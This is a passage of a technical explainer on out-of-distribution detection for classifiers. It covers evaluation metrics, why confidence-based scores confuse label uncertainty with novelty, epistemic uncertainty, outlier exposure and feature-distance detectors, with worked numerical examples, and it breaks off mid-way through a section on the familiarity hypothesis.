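# Out-of-distribution detection when a conceptually new input looks statistically ordinary

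## What it means for a new case to look statistically ordinary

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the branch of machine learning that deals with recognising inputs from a different source than a model's training data. Models tend to perform well on new examples from the training source, called in-distribution (ID) inputs, and less well on everything else, often with no outward sign of the drop. A detector flags OOD inputs so that a person or a simpler backup system can take over.

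Classifiers need out-of-distribution detection because their list of answers is fixed. A network with outputs for cat, aeroplane and truck assigns one of those three labels to every picture, including pictures of dogs. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) calls this closed-set recognition and points out that such networks operate in an open world.

Detectors use measurements such as the classifier's confidence, the activity of an inner layer, or an estimate of how probable the input is, and compare them with the values that familiar inputs usually produce. A new case looks statistically ordinary when all the measured values fall within their usual ranges. This depends on what the detector measures, since a photograph can have typical brightness and produce typical confidence but be unusual in some way that wasn't measured. An input can therefore be a kind of thing for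 which the model has no concept and still produce normal values on every measurement.

### From a score to an alarm

Dietterich (2021), in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, describes a classifier his group built to identify freshwater insects from photographs in order to judge the health of streams. It covered 54 classes with about 90% accuracy. But the United States alone has about 1,200 species, and field samples also contain small rocks, leaves and rubbish.

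A detector for this classifier takes a photograph x and computes a score s(x), which is higher the more novel the photograph looks. (Many papers score familiarity instead.) If s(x) exceeds a threshold τ, the detector raises an alarm and an expert looks at the specimen. A known insect can trigger a false alarm, and an unknown one can pass and be counted under the wrong name. Raising τ reduces false alarms but lets more unknown insects pass. A simple estimate in 2011 put both error rates at 20% at the threshold where they were equal, and Dietterich considered the classifier unusable until someone solved the problem of unknown species.

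False alarms are much easier to control than misses. To hold false alarms at 5%, the designer only has to score a batch of known insects and set τ at the value that 95% of them stay below. To hold misses at 5%, the designer needs to know how unknown insects score, but lacks examples of them.

Researchers usually compare detectors by two figures. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random OOD input gets a more novel score than a random ID input:

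AUROC = P( s(x_OOD) > s(x_ID) )

If an unknown insect outscores a known one in 80 of 100 random pairs, AUROC is 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5. FPR95 is the percentage of OOD inputs that pass as familiar when the threshold is set so that 95% of ID inputs pass. If 950 of 1,000 known insects and 300 of 1,000 unknown ones pass at threshold τ, FPR95 is 30%. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses this definition and reports a method that cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. Dietterich's lecture instead sets the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of novel inputs, then measures the percentage of known inputs wrongly flagged as novel. Similar percentages in two papers can therefore measure different things.

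AUROC can mislead because it measures only ranking. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. Its confidence still had an AUROC of 0.90 for separating digits from noise, meaning that the digit got the higher confidence in nine out of ten pairs of one digit and one noise image.

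### Changes in appearance and changes in kind

Under covariate shift, the input's appearance changes but its correct label stays the same, as when a runway is covered in fog. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) gives weather, lighting and sensor characteristics as typical causes. Under semantic shift, the content changes and none of the model's labels is correct. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that classifies cats and dogs receiving an image of an aeroplane.

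Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, argue that a model should tolerate a new camera or different image compression and flag only changes in content. What counts as content depends on the task. A kitchen with a bed in the middle is anomalous for a system that classifies scenes, but a system that recognises objects should just recognise the bed. Their rule describes how a model should ideally behave. If fog does mislead a classifier, its operator will still want a warning, even though the content has not changed.

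Semantic shifts also come in degrees. For a model of the handwritten digits 1 to 5, a 6 is near OOD and a picture of a shoe is far OOD. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) defines the scale by how similar in meaning the new classes are to the training classes, and describes near OOD as generally the harder problem. One reason, according to Dietterich, is that separate image collections differ in their overall statistics, so a detector can tell digits from shoes by those statistics alone. They don't help it detect a held-out digit from the same collection. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for the tendency of networks to confidently mistake very similar new categories for old ones.

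Formal definitions disagree about whether semantic shift, in which new classes appear, must noticeably change the distribution of inputs, p(x). Covariate shift changes p(x) but not p(y|x), the way labels depend on inputs. For semantic shift, the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) holds that a change in the distribution of labels also changes p(x). *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) instead has new classes appearing while p(x) stays approximately the same. Both can be right about a dog among cats, aeroplanes and trucks. Dogs do change the distribution of pictures, but the change may be small or may not affect anything that a detector measures.

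### New classes, new arrangements, new distinctions

Three kinds of novelty can fall within familiar ranges. The simplest is a new class whose members share features with known ones. Li and colleagues trained an image network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A detector that measures how far the network's internal activity is from its usual pattern reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network presumably told cats from trucks by fur, legs and ears, which dogs also have.

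An input can be new only in how it combines familiar parts. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, describe Tesla cars whose driver-assistance system disengaged because of traffic lights on the back of a lorry. The lights were out of service, but a component that reported them as traffic lights was correct. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025), a paper on models that handle images and text together, attributes the novelty to the relation "carried on", which violates what a driving scene normally allows. A monitor that checks each object separately finds nothing unusual.

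A new distinction is a difference among inputs that the model treats as alike. Suppose a network has learned to tell faces apart using little information about expression, and it is then given a face with an expression that was not in its training data. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2025) shows a case like this, in which the network's features barely respond to the eyebrows and mouth. The face is of a familiar kind, and only the expression, which the features barely capture, is new.

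If the change does not affect the score, a better threshold does not help in any of these cases. Whether the change can affect the score depends on what the model represents internally.

### What it is to lack a concept

As a working definition, a concept is an internal state that separates cases in a category from other cases and that the model can use. An experimenter can test both whether the state separates the cases and whether the model can use it. The definition leaves aside whether the model understands anything in a richer sense.

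"The model lacks the concept" can then mean quite different things:

- No output label exists. The network of aeroplanes, cats and trucks has no output for "dog", which anyone can read off its list of classes. A large network may lack the label and still satisfy both halves of the definition, if some other part of the system puts the difference to work.
- The features separate the new cases, but nothing uses the difference. Features here are the activations of an inner layer, usually the last before the class scores. Dogs might occupy a corner of their own in that layer while the class scores come out as they do for cats.
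- The features do not separate the new cases at all. Dogs and cats produce the same activations, and no detector that reads only those features can tell them apart, whatever its formula.

A probe is a small classifier that an experimenter trains on the features, using labelled examples of the novelty. It can show whether the features contain information about the novelty that the detector isn't using, or whether that information is missing. A working detector never has those labelled examples in advance, so the probe is only a diagnostic tool.

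Dietterich reports an experiment of this kind by Risheek Garrepalli on two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Garrepalli treated six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as known and four as novel, and split CIFAR-100 into 80 and 20. He trained a network on the known classes and scored test images by the usual method, the highest class score. He then trained a probe, a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, on the same features with examples of both groups. Finally he trained a fresh network on all the classes and fitted the probe to its features. The AUROC values were:

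| How known and novel images are told apart | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual score, network trained on known classes | 0.776 | 0.717 |
| Probe on the features of that network | 0.905 | 0.789 |
| Probe on the features of a network trained on all classes | 0.987 | 0.809 |

On CIFAR-10, the probe outperforms the usual score by 0.129, so the features contained information about the novel classes that the score did not use. Training the network itself on the novel classes added another 0.082, which reflects information the original features lacked. The original network therefore had both unused and missing information, which suggests treating the lack of a concept as a matter of degree. CIFAR-100 is harder to interpret because even the network trained on all the classes reached only 0.809, and the remainder may reflect the limits of the network or the probe as much as anything about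 concepts.

A probe may fail to find a difference only because it is too weak. Li and colleagues use a linear probe in their tests, and a more flexible one might find differences that it misses. Even when a probe succeeds, it shows that an experimenter can read the difference but doesn't show whether the model uses it. Testing that requires changing the model's internal state and checking whether its outputs change accordingly.

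The 0.537 figure for the dogs needs the same caution. Li and colleagues attribute it to a network that never learned what separates dogs from cats, and their plot of the features shows heavy overlap. A low distance score alone would not have proved this explanation, because the score can also be low when the features do contain the difference.

### Unusual and not understood

Many detectors measure how unusual an input is, in the hope that the unusual and the unknown coincide. Often they do not.

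A rare input can still belong to a known class. An insect that lost three legs in the net may get a high novelty score even though the classifier assigns it to the right class. More generally, Li and colleagues note that an outlier may come from a sparse region of the training distribution, without any distribution shift.

A case can look common but be of an unknown kind. Ahmed and Courville imagine training data in which only one kind of animal has fur. A classifier can then recognize that animal by the texture of its fur, ignore its shape, and still do well on its tests. When it is given a new kind of furry animal with a different shape, the classifier assigns the familiar label, and the detector doesn't flag the error. Raising τ would keep the detector from flagging the damaged insect, but it would also miss more unknown animals. Lowering τ would have the opposite effect.

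Inputs of a new kind do sometimes look statistically unusual. Fisher's iris data, a standard teaching example in statistics, include petal length and sepal length for flowers of three species. Suppose a classifier has been trained on versicolor and virginica and is then given a setosa. Setosa petals are much shorter, so the flower is an obvious outlier on a plot of the two lengths. If versicolor or virginica is the new species instead, the two lengths together still set most of its flowers apart from the known species.

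The outlier assumption holds here because somebody measured petal length, which differs in the new species, and because neither known species has petals in the new species' length range. The choice to measure petal length did not depend on which two species the classifier knew.

Learned features remove that independence. Training rewards a deep network for keeping information that helps to separate the known classes, but not for keeping anything else. A network trained on photographs of versicolor and virginica might rely on petal length, in which case setosa would stand out. But it might instead rely on some detail of colour, and setosa's short petals might then have no effect on the layer that the detector uses. In Dietterich's formal description, a classifier models p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, while anomaly detection needs p(x) or the distribution of inputs within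 each class. Garrepalli's probe showed that in practice networks keep more information than they need for classification. It is hard to know beforehand how much they keep and whether it includes what will matter for a new case.

### Where the methods come from

The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) traces OOD detection to two older lines of work, novelty detection (Markou and Singh, 2003) and open-set recognition (Scheirer and colleagues, 2013). An open-set recogniser has to classify inputs from known classes and reject inputs from unknown ones. Scheirer and colleagues used the term "open space risk" for the risk of labelling data far from any known training sample. Bendale and Boult observe that this definition doesn't specify how to measure distance or in which space. For deep networks, they measured it in feature space, where whether an input counts as far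 depends on the choice of features.

The name "out-of-distribution detection" goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). They scored an input's familiarity by the largest probability that a classifier assigned to any class, and used existing datasets as out-of-distribution inputs. The score worked better when the new inputs were further from the training data. It reached an AUROC of 0.95 when a classifier for ten kinds of object received photographs of scenes, but 0.61 when a part-of-speech tagger trained on newswire received weblogs, which are close to newswire in style. Five years later, the survey still described this baseline as hard to surpass.

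Bendale and Boult had doubts about the approach in the same year. They wrote that a threshold on the output probability rejects uncertain predictions rather than unknown classes, and that only a small fraction of unknown inputs make a network uncertain about every class it knows.

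## Thresholds on a classifier's confidence

Bendale and Boult's distinction between uncertain predictions and unknown classes matters for detectors that use only a classifier's outputs. These detectors are popular because they work with an already trained classifier and require no retraining or examples of novelty. They work to the extent that the classifier is less confident about new kinds of object than about known ones.

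### Four scores from one set of outputs

A classifier with K classes computes a logit z_k, a raw score, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Four common detector scores start from these numbers:

- Maximum softmax probability (MSP), Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, is the largest probability, max_k p_k.
- Predictive entropy is −Σ_k p_k log p_k. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same share.
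- Maximum logit is max_k z_k, the largest raw score before the softmax.
- The energy score is log Σ_k exp(z_k), which *SABRE* (2026) traces to work by Liu and colleagues in 2020. Some papers put a minus sign in front.

High entropy counts as a sign of novelty, as do low values of MSP, the maximum logit and the energy score. MSP and entropy depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves both unchanged, while the maximum logit and the energy score rise by 5. The logarithm of MSP equals the maximum logit minus the energy score.

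Take a classifier that knows only cats and dogs. Suppose it tells them apart largely by pointed ears, and that the wing tips and tail of an aeroplane set off the same response. The aeroplane might then get a logit of 6 for cat and 0 for dog. Here it is next to two invented photographs of dogs:

| Photograph | Logits (cat, dog) | MSP | Entropy | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
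| Aeroplane | (6, 0) | 0.998 | 0.017 | 6 | 6.002 |
| Dog half hidden by a sofa | (1, 3) | 0.881 | 0.365 | 3 | 3.127 |
| Dog in full view | (6, 12) | 0.998 | 0.017 | 12 | 12.002 |

The aeroplane looks more familiar than the half-hidden dog on all four scores. It ties with the dog in full view on MSP and entropy, because both photographs have a gap of 6 between their logits. It scores lower than the dog in full view only on the maximum logit and the energy score. A threshold of 8 on either of these would reject both the aeroplane and the half-hidden dog.

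ODIN, a refinement of MSP, divides the logits by a constant called the temperature before the softmax, and also alters the input slightly. With two classes, the temperature cannot change how inputs rank, because MSP still rises with the gap between the two logits. With more classes, it can change the ranking, because at a high temperature the score depends more on how far the top logit is above the average of all the logits and less on the second-highest logit.

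### Which known class, or any known class

In a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2025, Li and colleagues argue that no choice among these scores solves the underlying problem. A detector has to establish whether an input belongs to any known class, but the scores measure how clearly it belongs to one known class rather than another. Li and colleagues object that detectors use label uncertainty, their term for doubt about which known class an input belongs to, as a stand-in for doubt about whether it belongs to any of them.

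Elementary probability separates the two. If "known" means that the photograph shows either a cat or a dog, then

P(cat | x) = P(cat | x, known) × P(known | x)

The softmax output estimates the first factor. For the aeroplane, that estimate is 0.998, which isn't absurd, because pointed shapes would favour the cat if we knew the picture showed a cat or a dog. The second factor is close to zero for the aeroplane, but it was 1 for every training photograph, so training did not require the network to learn to estimate it.

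The maximum logit and the energy score also depend on the overall level of the logits, so they could avoid this problem if that level tracked how familiar an input is. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes the energy score as reflecting how likely a sample is to belong to the training distribution. The level of the logits may track familiarity in practice, but the usual training loss, cross-entropy, does not require it to. The loss is −log p_y, where y is the correct class, and it depends on the logits only through the softmax. If a network added 10 to both logits for half of its training photographs, its loss would stay the same.

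Another option is to replace the softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, as *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) does for plant diseases. A softmax forces the probabilities to add up to one, which can inflate confidence on OOD inputs. With separate outputs, the aeroplane could in principle get a low value for both cat and dog. But the cat output would still have been trained only on cats and dogs, and pointed wing tips could still raise its value.

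All these scores also inherit whatever the inner layers have lost, because a network computes its logits from its features.

### Familiar images that look new

A classifier can be unsure about an image for reasons other than novelty. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, contains many pictures with more than one valid label. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, which are separate classes, and a good classifier should divide its probability among them.

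Li and colleagues used human annotations to pick out photographs that fit several ImageNet labels. Five models were on average much less certain about these than about other ImageNet photographs. Li and colleagues then compared the multi-label photographs with ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from ImageNet's larger parent collection that belong to none of the thousand classes. The scores could barely separate the two sets, with an AUROC of only about 0.6, though the test is deliberately hard because it leaves out all the easy in-distribution images.

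Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, found the same weakness on a larger scale. They collected 56 existing versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in how they had been trained on ImageNet. MSP separated ID images from OOD images with an average AUROC of 0.907 when the classifier had labelled the ID images correctly, but only 0.677 when it had labelled them incorrectly. The AUROC of a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training examples in feature space dropped much less, from 0.891 to 0.840. The problem is therefore worst for scores based on confidence. *A Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2024) had already described the difficulty of separating misclassified ID images from OOD images as an overlooked limitation.

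Errors in the training labels make the overlap worse. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that these errors cause the classifier to misclassify some ID images with low confidence, and that these images have energy scores in the same range as OOD images. This can happen even when the classifier looks accurate on a clean test set.

Some apparent false alarms may be correct, however, because the image's label is wrong. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) points out that OOD research treats ImageNet's validation labels as clean, even though other research documents how often they are wrong. The benchmark uses images with verified label errors as near-OOD test cases.

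### New images that look certain

When a classifier lacks a concept, the more serious error is a confident answer to a new kind of image. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell automobiles from trucks and then showed it dogs. It classified them as trucks with almost the same confidence as it had for real trucks, so a threshold that rejected the dogs would also have rejected the trucks. The pictures were clearly of dogs, so poor image quality does not explain the result.

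They also tested 14 larger models with ImageNet as the familiar source. The OOD images came from ImageNet-OOD, iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals) and Textures (close-up surfaces and patterns). Averaged over all models and collections, MSP had an FPR95 of 66.5% and the other three scores each had one above 60%, so most OOD images passed as familiar. On the "Striped" class of Textures, all the scores performed close to guessing. A picture of stripes belongs to none of ImageNet's thousand classes, but stripes help to identify some of them, such as zebras.

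Which score does better depends on the dataset. On Textures, the maximum logit had a lower FPR95 than MSP for all 14 models (54% against 66% for a standard ResNet-50). On ImageNet-OOD, whose images are closer to the training data, the maximum logit did slightly worse than MSP for most models (80% against 77% for the same ResNet-50). The level of the logits seems to help most when the new images look very different from the training images.

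The results for text are harder to interpret. BART, a language model, had been trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Li and colleagues tested it on SNLI, which poses the same task with sentences from image captions, and found an FPR95 of about 95% for every score. But the three labels still apply to those sentences, so this is a covariate shift, and a model that classifies them correctly need not reject them. QNLI, which they took from a benchmark built on questions about Wikipedia, is a better test of a new task. They report an FPR95 above 92% in their text but 83% to 88% in their table, so most of the new inputs passed in either case.

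A classifier can be confident even about inputs far from its training data. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. This divides the input space into regions, and the network is linear within each one. An input that keeps moving in one direction eventually stays in a single region, where every logit changes at a constant rate. The gap between the top two logits then normally grows without limit, and MSP approaches 1. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) cites this behaviour as a reason it is unsafe to treat OOD scores as measures of uncertainty.

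### Ensembles and the two parts of uncertainty

If one network can be confidently wrong about an aeroplane, several networks might at least disagree about it. A deep ensemble consists of several networks that start training from different random values. Bayesian methods work with a probability distribution over the network's parameters θ. Both average the predictions, and the entropy of the average splits into two parts:

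H( E_θ[ p(y | x, θ) ] ) = E_θ[ H( p(y | x, θ) ) ] + I(y; θ)

The left side is the total predictive uncertainty. The first term on the right, the average entropy of the individual predictions, is the aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data. The second term, the mutual information between the label and the parameters, is the epistemic uncertainty, which measures how much the networks disagree.

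Suppose two networks both give cat and dog a probability of 50%. The total uncertainty is 0.693, all of it aleatoric. If one network instead gives cat 99% and the other gives dog 99%, the average probabilities and the total uncertainty stay the same, but 0.637 of the total is now epistemic. A detector that uses only the epistemic part can therefore accept an ambiguous photograph and flag one on which the networks disagree. But if both networks give the aeroplane a 99.8% probability of being a cat, the epistemic part is zero and the detector accepts it. This can easily happen because both networks learned from the same data and may rely on pointed ears to identify cats.

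Separating the two parts helps with some false alarms. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (2025) describes a laser-scanned street scene in which a deep ensemble, scored by total entropy, missed a placard it should have flagged and raised a false alarm along the border between pavement and vegetation, where the correct label was ambiguous. The paper's own epistemic score matched the new objects more closely, though it was also high for some known ones, such as fences and cyclists.

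Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as ID data grow, whereas the number of unknown things in the world does not. In a model where only the last layer is uncertain, the variance of a logit for an input with features h is roughly

hᵀ A⁻¹ h / n

where n is the number of training examples and A summarises how much information an average example carries about each weight. As n grows, the variance approaches zero for any h, whether it comes from a cat or an aeroplane. With unlimited photographs of cats and dogs, the model would be certain of its parameters and have no epistemic uncertainty left to flag the aeroplane. Li and colleagues tested this with a Bayesian last layer for three classes, aeroplane, dog and truck. As they added training data, detection got worse and approached that of a single ordinary network.

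If a feature is always zero in the training data, however, no amount of that data constrains its weight, A has no inverse, and the uncertainty in that direction does not shrink. An aeroplane that activated such a feature could keep a high epistemic uncertainty no matter how many cats and dogs the model was trained on. But the method still fails for an aeroplane whose features all look ordinary.

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* by working out the best possible score for each task. For OOD detection, that score is the ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x), which compares how probable the input is under the new source and under the training source. It doesn't depend on the labels. Common epistemic measures instead estimate regret, which is a model's expected error beyond that of the best possible predictor.

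They then compared the two in practice on CIFAR-10 test images, each labelled by about fifty people, so they could calculate the regret. They ranked 14 uncertainty methods by how well they identified regret and by how well they detected OOD images. The correlation between the rankings was 0.18 for near OOD and 0.04 for far OOD, where 1 would mean the same order. Chance is unlikely to explain the mismatch, since the regret rankings from repeated runs had a correlation of 0.93 with each other. The mismatch was smaller for photographs of faces with estimates of age, where the correlations were 0.64 and 0.47.

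Researchers have not settled on how to handle this. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) still calls OOD detection a common benchmark for epistemic methods and uses it. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) cites Li and colleagues as a reason to leave OOD detection out of the main evaluation, and reports the results separately for readers who want them.

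### Training on outliers

Outlier exposure changes the training instead of the score. The designer collects images from outside the known classes and trains the network to be uncertain about them. The loss is

L = E_in[ CE(f(x), y) ] + α E_out[ CE(f(x′), u) ]

CE is the cross-entropy, f(x) is the network's output, and u is the uniform distribution, which gives each class the same probability. The first term rewards correct labels on ID images. The second term, weighted by α, is lowest when all the logits for an outlier x′ are equal. If the outliers include aeroplanes, training pushes the logits of (6, 0) towards each other and MSP towards 0.5.

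*AP-OOD* (2026) notes that it is hard in practice to find outliers that fully represent those the model might meet later, so the method uses a large and varied collection as a stand-in. How well the method works depends on whether the responses it trains carry over to inputs outside the collection.

Li and colleagues tried this on a ResNet-18 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with a separate image collection as outliers and α set to 0.5. Detection improved on most of the collections with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. The network also lost accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. On images with a covariate shift, such as blurred or noisy versions and photographs of the same classes from other sources, accuracy fell by more than 10%. A plausible reason is that a blurred dog shares some features with the outliers, so the network spreads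 its probability across classes when it should still classify the image as a dog.

The loss used in outlier exposure is also limited because the network has no output for "none of these" and must mark an outlier by giving every class the same probability. If the only classes are cat and dog, an ambiguous photograph that might show either should get the same output. Outlier exposure then trains the network to represent novelty as label uncertainty, which is the confusion that Li and colleagues describe.

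### A class for everything else

The designer can avoid that confusion by adding an extra output, class K+1 ("other"), and training it on examples that belong to none of the original K classes. The network can then confidently label the aeroplane "other" while still splitting its probability between cat and dog for an ambiguous animal. Li and colleagues regard this as the most natural of the repairs they consider, because the network's possible answers now include the right one.

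How well an "other" class works depends on the examples used to train it. Li and colleagues trained a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboard and porcupine, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", and tested it on the remaining classes. It recognised bottles and cans as "other", since they resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which they describe as closer to the known classes. The network had only learned to tell cups and skyscrapers from keyboards and porcupines, and in that task fur is a good sign of a known class.

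Two kinds of outside object are very few, and a designer with a broad collection would do better. The measure of similarity is also rough. Li and colleagues used BERT, a language model, to compare class names, and the word "mouse" may be close to "keyboard" for reasons unrelated to the animals in the pictures. But even with improvements, the results would still depend on the chosen examples. Li and colleagues mention self-driving cars, whose designers know that unfamiliar things will turn up but not what they will be.

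### Why the simple scores survive

A score that measures the wrong quantity can still be useful if that quantity usually correlates with the right one. Li and colleagues themselves describe MSP and similar scores as highly competitive, even on newer benchmarks. Across 54 models, they found that MSP's AUROC generally rose with ImageNet accuracy, though less regularly above about 75%. Krumpl and colleagues found that OOD detection, averaged over 21 detectors, improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the standard ResNet-50, and then declined slightly.

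Their comparison of 21 detectors is less favourable to MSP, which was among the lower-ranked on average. SCALE, a method that first reshapes the activity of an inner layer, had the best average rank. But methods of this type typically go on to compute an energy score, so they still use the classifier's outputs. No detector was best in every setting. SCALE did especially well with the standard training recipe, but its results varied a lot with other recipes.

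Confidence also helps identify a classifier's mistakes on familiar images, an advantage that OOD benchmarks do not count. In the same study, MSP separated correct from incorrect answers on familiar images with an AUROC of 0.848. The nearest-neighbour detector reached 0.632. GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from several inner layers and did well on OOD images, reached 0.500, which is no better than chance. *VOLTA* (2026) reports more generally that many methods that beat MSP at detecting OOD images are worse at identifying the classifier's mistakes on familiar ones. An operator who wants warnings of likely errors from any cause therefore has a good reason to keep MSP.

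Published responses to Li and colleagues have mostly extended their argument. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) calls his findings complementary but warns about how researchers measure failure. On a benchmark of scanned documents, a detector had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. The test was at fault, because the model had seen the supposedly new class in training. After Balachandran removed that class and retrained the model, the same detector reached 0.911. But across 19 settings without this mistake, a probe given labelled examples of the new class still scored between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector that had seen only in-distribution data matched it.

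## What a network's features show when the category is new

A classifier's logits keep only what helps distinguish the known classes, and Balachandran's probes suggest that its features can hold more information about a new category. Several detectors therefore skip the logits and compare an input's features with those of the training examples.

### Distance from the known classes

The best-known of these detectors uses the Mahalanobis distance, which Lee and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2018. The designer first runs the training images through the finished classifier and records the features h of each. Averaging them within each class c gives a class mean μ_c. The designer then subtracts each image's class mean from its features, pools the remainders from all classes, and computes a single covariance matrix Σ. This matrix describes how much each feature varies within a class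 and which features vary together. For a new input, the squared distance to class c is

d_c² = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

and the novelty score is the distance to the nearest class mean.

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ expresses each difference relative to the usual spread. Suppose a network has two uncorrelated features. One responds to fur and has a variance of 1 within each class, and the other responds to a bright background and has a variance of 16. The mean for cats is (8, 5). A cat on a white carpet with features (8, 11) has a squared distance of 6²/16 = 2.25. An animal with little fur and features (4, 5) has a squared distance of 4²/1 = 16. The cat is further from the mean in ordinary distance, but its difference adds little to the squared distance here because backgrounds vary so much.

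Nearest-neighbour detectors do without class means. They keep the features of the training images, scale each feature vector to length 1, and score a new input by its distance to the k-th closest training image:

s(x) = ‖ h/‖h‖ − h_(k)/‖h_(k)‖ ‖

The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. The score therefore depends on the proportions between features, not on how strongly the image activates them overall. It works for classes that form several clusters, but computing it requires searching the stored examples.

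Mahalanobis++, which Mueller and Hein proposed in 2025, applies the same scaling to the Mahalanobis distance: it sets every feature vector to length 1 before computing the means and the covariance. According to Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, this makes detection more robust across types of network. They test a version called RMDS++, which also includes an earlier correction. It fits one more mean and covariance to the whole training set, regardless of class, and subtracts the distance d₀² that they give:

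s(x) = min_c d_c² − d₀²

An image with odd lighting might be far from every class mean, but it would also be far from the overall mean, so much of the effect cancels.

### Missing features and irrelevant features

Li and colleagues argue that distance scores fail either because the network has no features that separate the new class from the known ones, or because it has them but the distance gives them too little weight.

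The network that classified aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy illustrates the first reason. Its task never required it to tell a cat from a dog, and its distance score had an AUROC of only 0.537 for dogs.

To estimate how much each reason contributes in larger networks, Li and colleagues used four ImageNet classifiers: two ResNets and two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They trained a linear probe on features of both ID and OOD images and tested it on images it had not seen. Even with OOD images in its training data, the probe could not fully separate ImageNet from the harder OOD collections. They attribute the shortfall, 1 minus the probe's AUROC, to indistinguishable features and call it irreducible error. Because the probe is linear, the shortfall is better read as an estimate.

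They then measured how much unhelpful features worsen detection with the Mahalanobis distance. They found the directions in which the features varied most across ID and OOD images combined, kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the highest AUROC, and recomputed the distance. AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, this nearly closed the gap between the ordinary distance and the probe. The figure overstates the gain because they chose the number of directions using the test results, but the gain is too large to dismiss.

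A distance computed over all of a network's features can hide a large difference in one direction. If the D features of known images follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around their class mean, the squared Mahalanobis distance to that mean averages D, with a standard deviation of √(2D). A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so the squared distance averages 2,048, with a standard deviation of 64. Suppose a new class differs from a known one by four standard deviations, but only in one direction. A detector that measured only that direction would separate the two classes with an AUROC above 0.99. The same difference raises the average squared distance over all features by only 4² = 16, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 64, so the full distance gives an AUROC of about 0.57. If the network had only 32 features, the full distance would give an AUROC of about 0.88.

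Which directions are unhelpful for detection depends on what the new inputs are. When Li and colleagues selected the 32 best directions for detecting ImageNet-OOD, detection of that collection improved, but detection of Textures and iNaturalist got considerably worse. A designer who doesn't know what the new inputs will be therefore can't choose in advance which directions to discard. ViM, a method that combines features with logits, and the correction that subtracts d₀² are attempts to make that choice from the training data alone. On the vision transformers, neither did much better than the plain Mahalanobis distance, and sometimes they did worse. Adding the distance to the classifier's confidence helped some models on Textures but brought no clear benefit on the other two collections.

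### What larger models add

A network that has learned more features should be more likely to have the ones needed to detect a new category. Li and colleagues compared twelve models of different sizes and kinds of pre-training. The largest was ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a vision transformer pre-trained on internet-scale images without labels. The probe's error on ImageNet-OOD fell very slowly as models grew, and was still above 5% for the largest. On every model, the best of six ordinary detectors did worse than the probe, and choosing the right directions again recovered much of the difference.

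Pre-training on a wider range of classes had a clearer effect. In a comparison of 54 models, those pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-OOD's images, had much higher AUROC on ImageNet-OOD than the others, but nearly the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet. These models had already seen the supposedly new classes during pre-training, so their results are weak evidence about classes that are new to a model. The results do suggest that a model learns features for a category most reliably by training on that category.

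### The familiarity hypothesis

If a network often lacks features for new classes, it is surprising that detectors work as well as they do. Dietterich and Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis in 2022 to explain this. Under this hypothesis, a detector that uses the maximum logit succeeds mainly by responding to the absence of familiar features in a new image, rather than the presence of anything new. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* cites this explanation alongside its own account of confident mistakes.

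The reasoning starts from how the last layer works. Leaving out a constant, the logit of class k is a weighted sum of the features:

z_k = Σ_j w_kj h_j

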